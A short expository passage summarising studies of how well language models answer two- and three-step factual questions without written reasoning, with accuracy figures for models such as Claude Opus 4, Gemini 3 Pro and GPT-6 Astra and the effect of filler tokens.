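Larger models do much better on two-step questions about facts they have already learned. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. There is a small chance that Gemini did some hidden written reasoning, since its reasoning mode can't be turned off.

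The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini include the benefit of filler, which was the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without filler, Opus 4 scored 17% and Gemini 46%. Filler adds no information, but it gives the model more tokens at which to compute, so a search for the intermediate value should include those tokens.

Steps that depend on each other are much harder for a model than steps it can take in parallel. In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 added two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and an age at death, with 85.7% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 7.3% when it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%.

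*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, September 2026) reported a large further improvement. To answer one question, a model had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in that surname, and name the element with that atomic number. GPT-6 Astra was always right, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30% of the time. A longer version described Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace. Astra's accuracy was 20% on that version, 62% when the question named the birthplace, and 70% when it named the river. This is roughly what one would expect if the model works through the chain and sometimes fails at a step, but the test was informal and covered only 24 prompts.

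Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps and Sol two or three, and suspects that the difference comes from Astra's looped architecture. This is plausible because looping gave Zhang and colleagues' small network a second chance to look up facts stored in its early layers.
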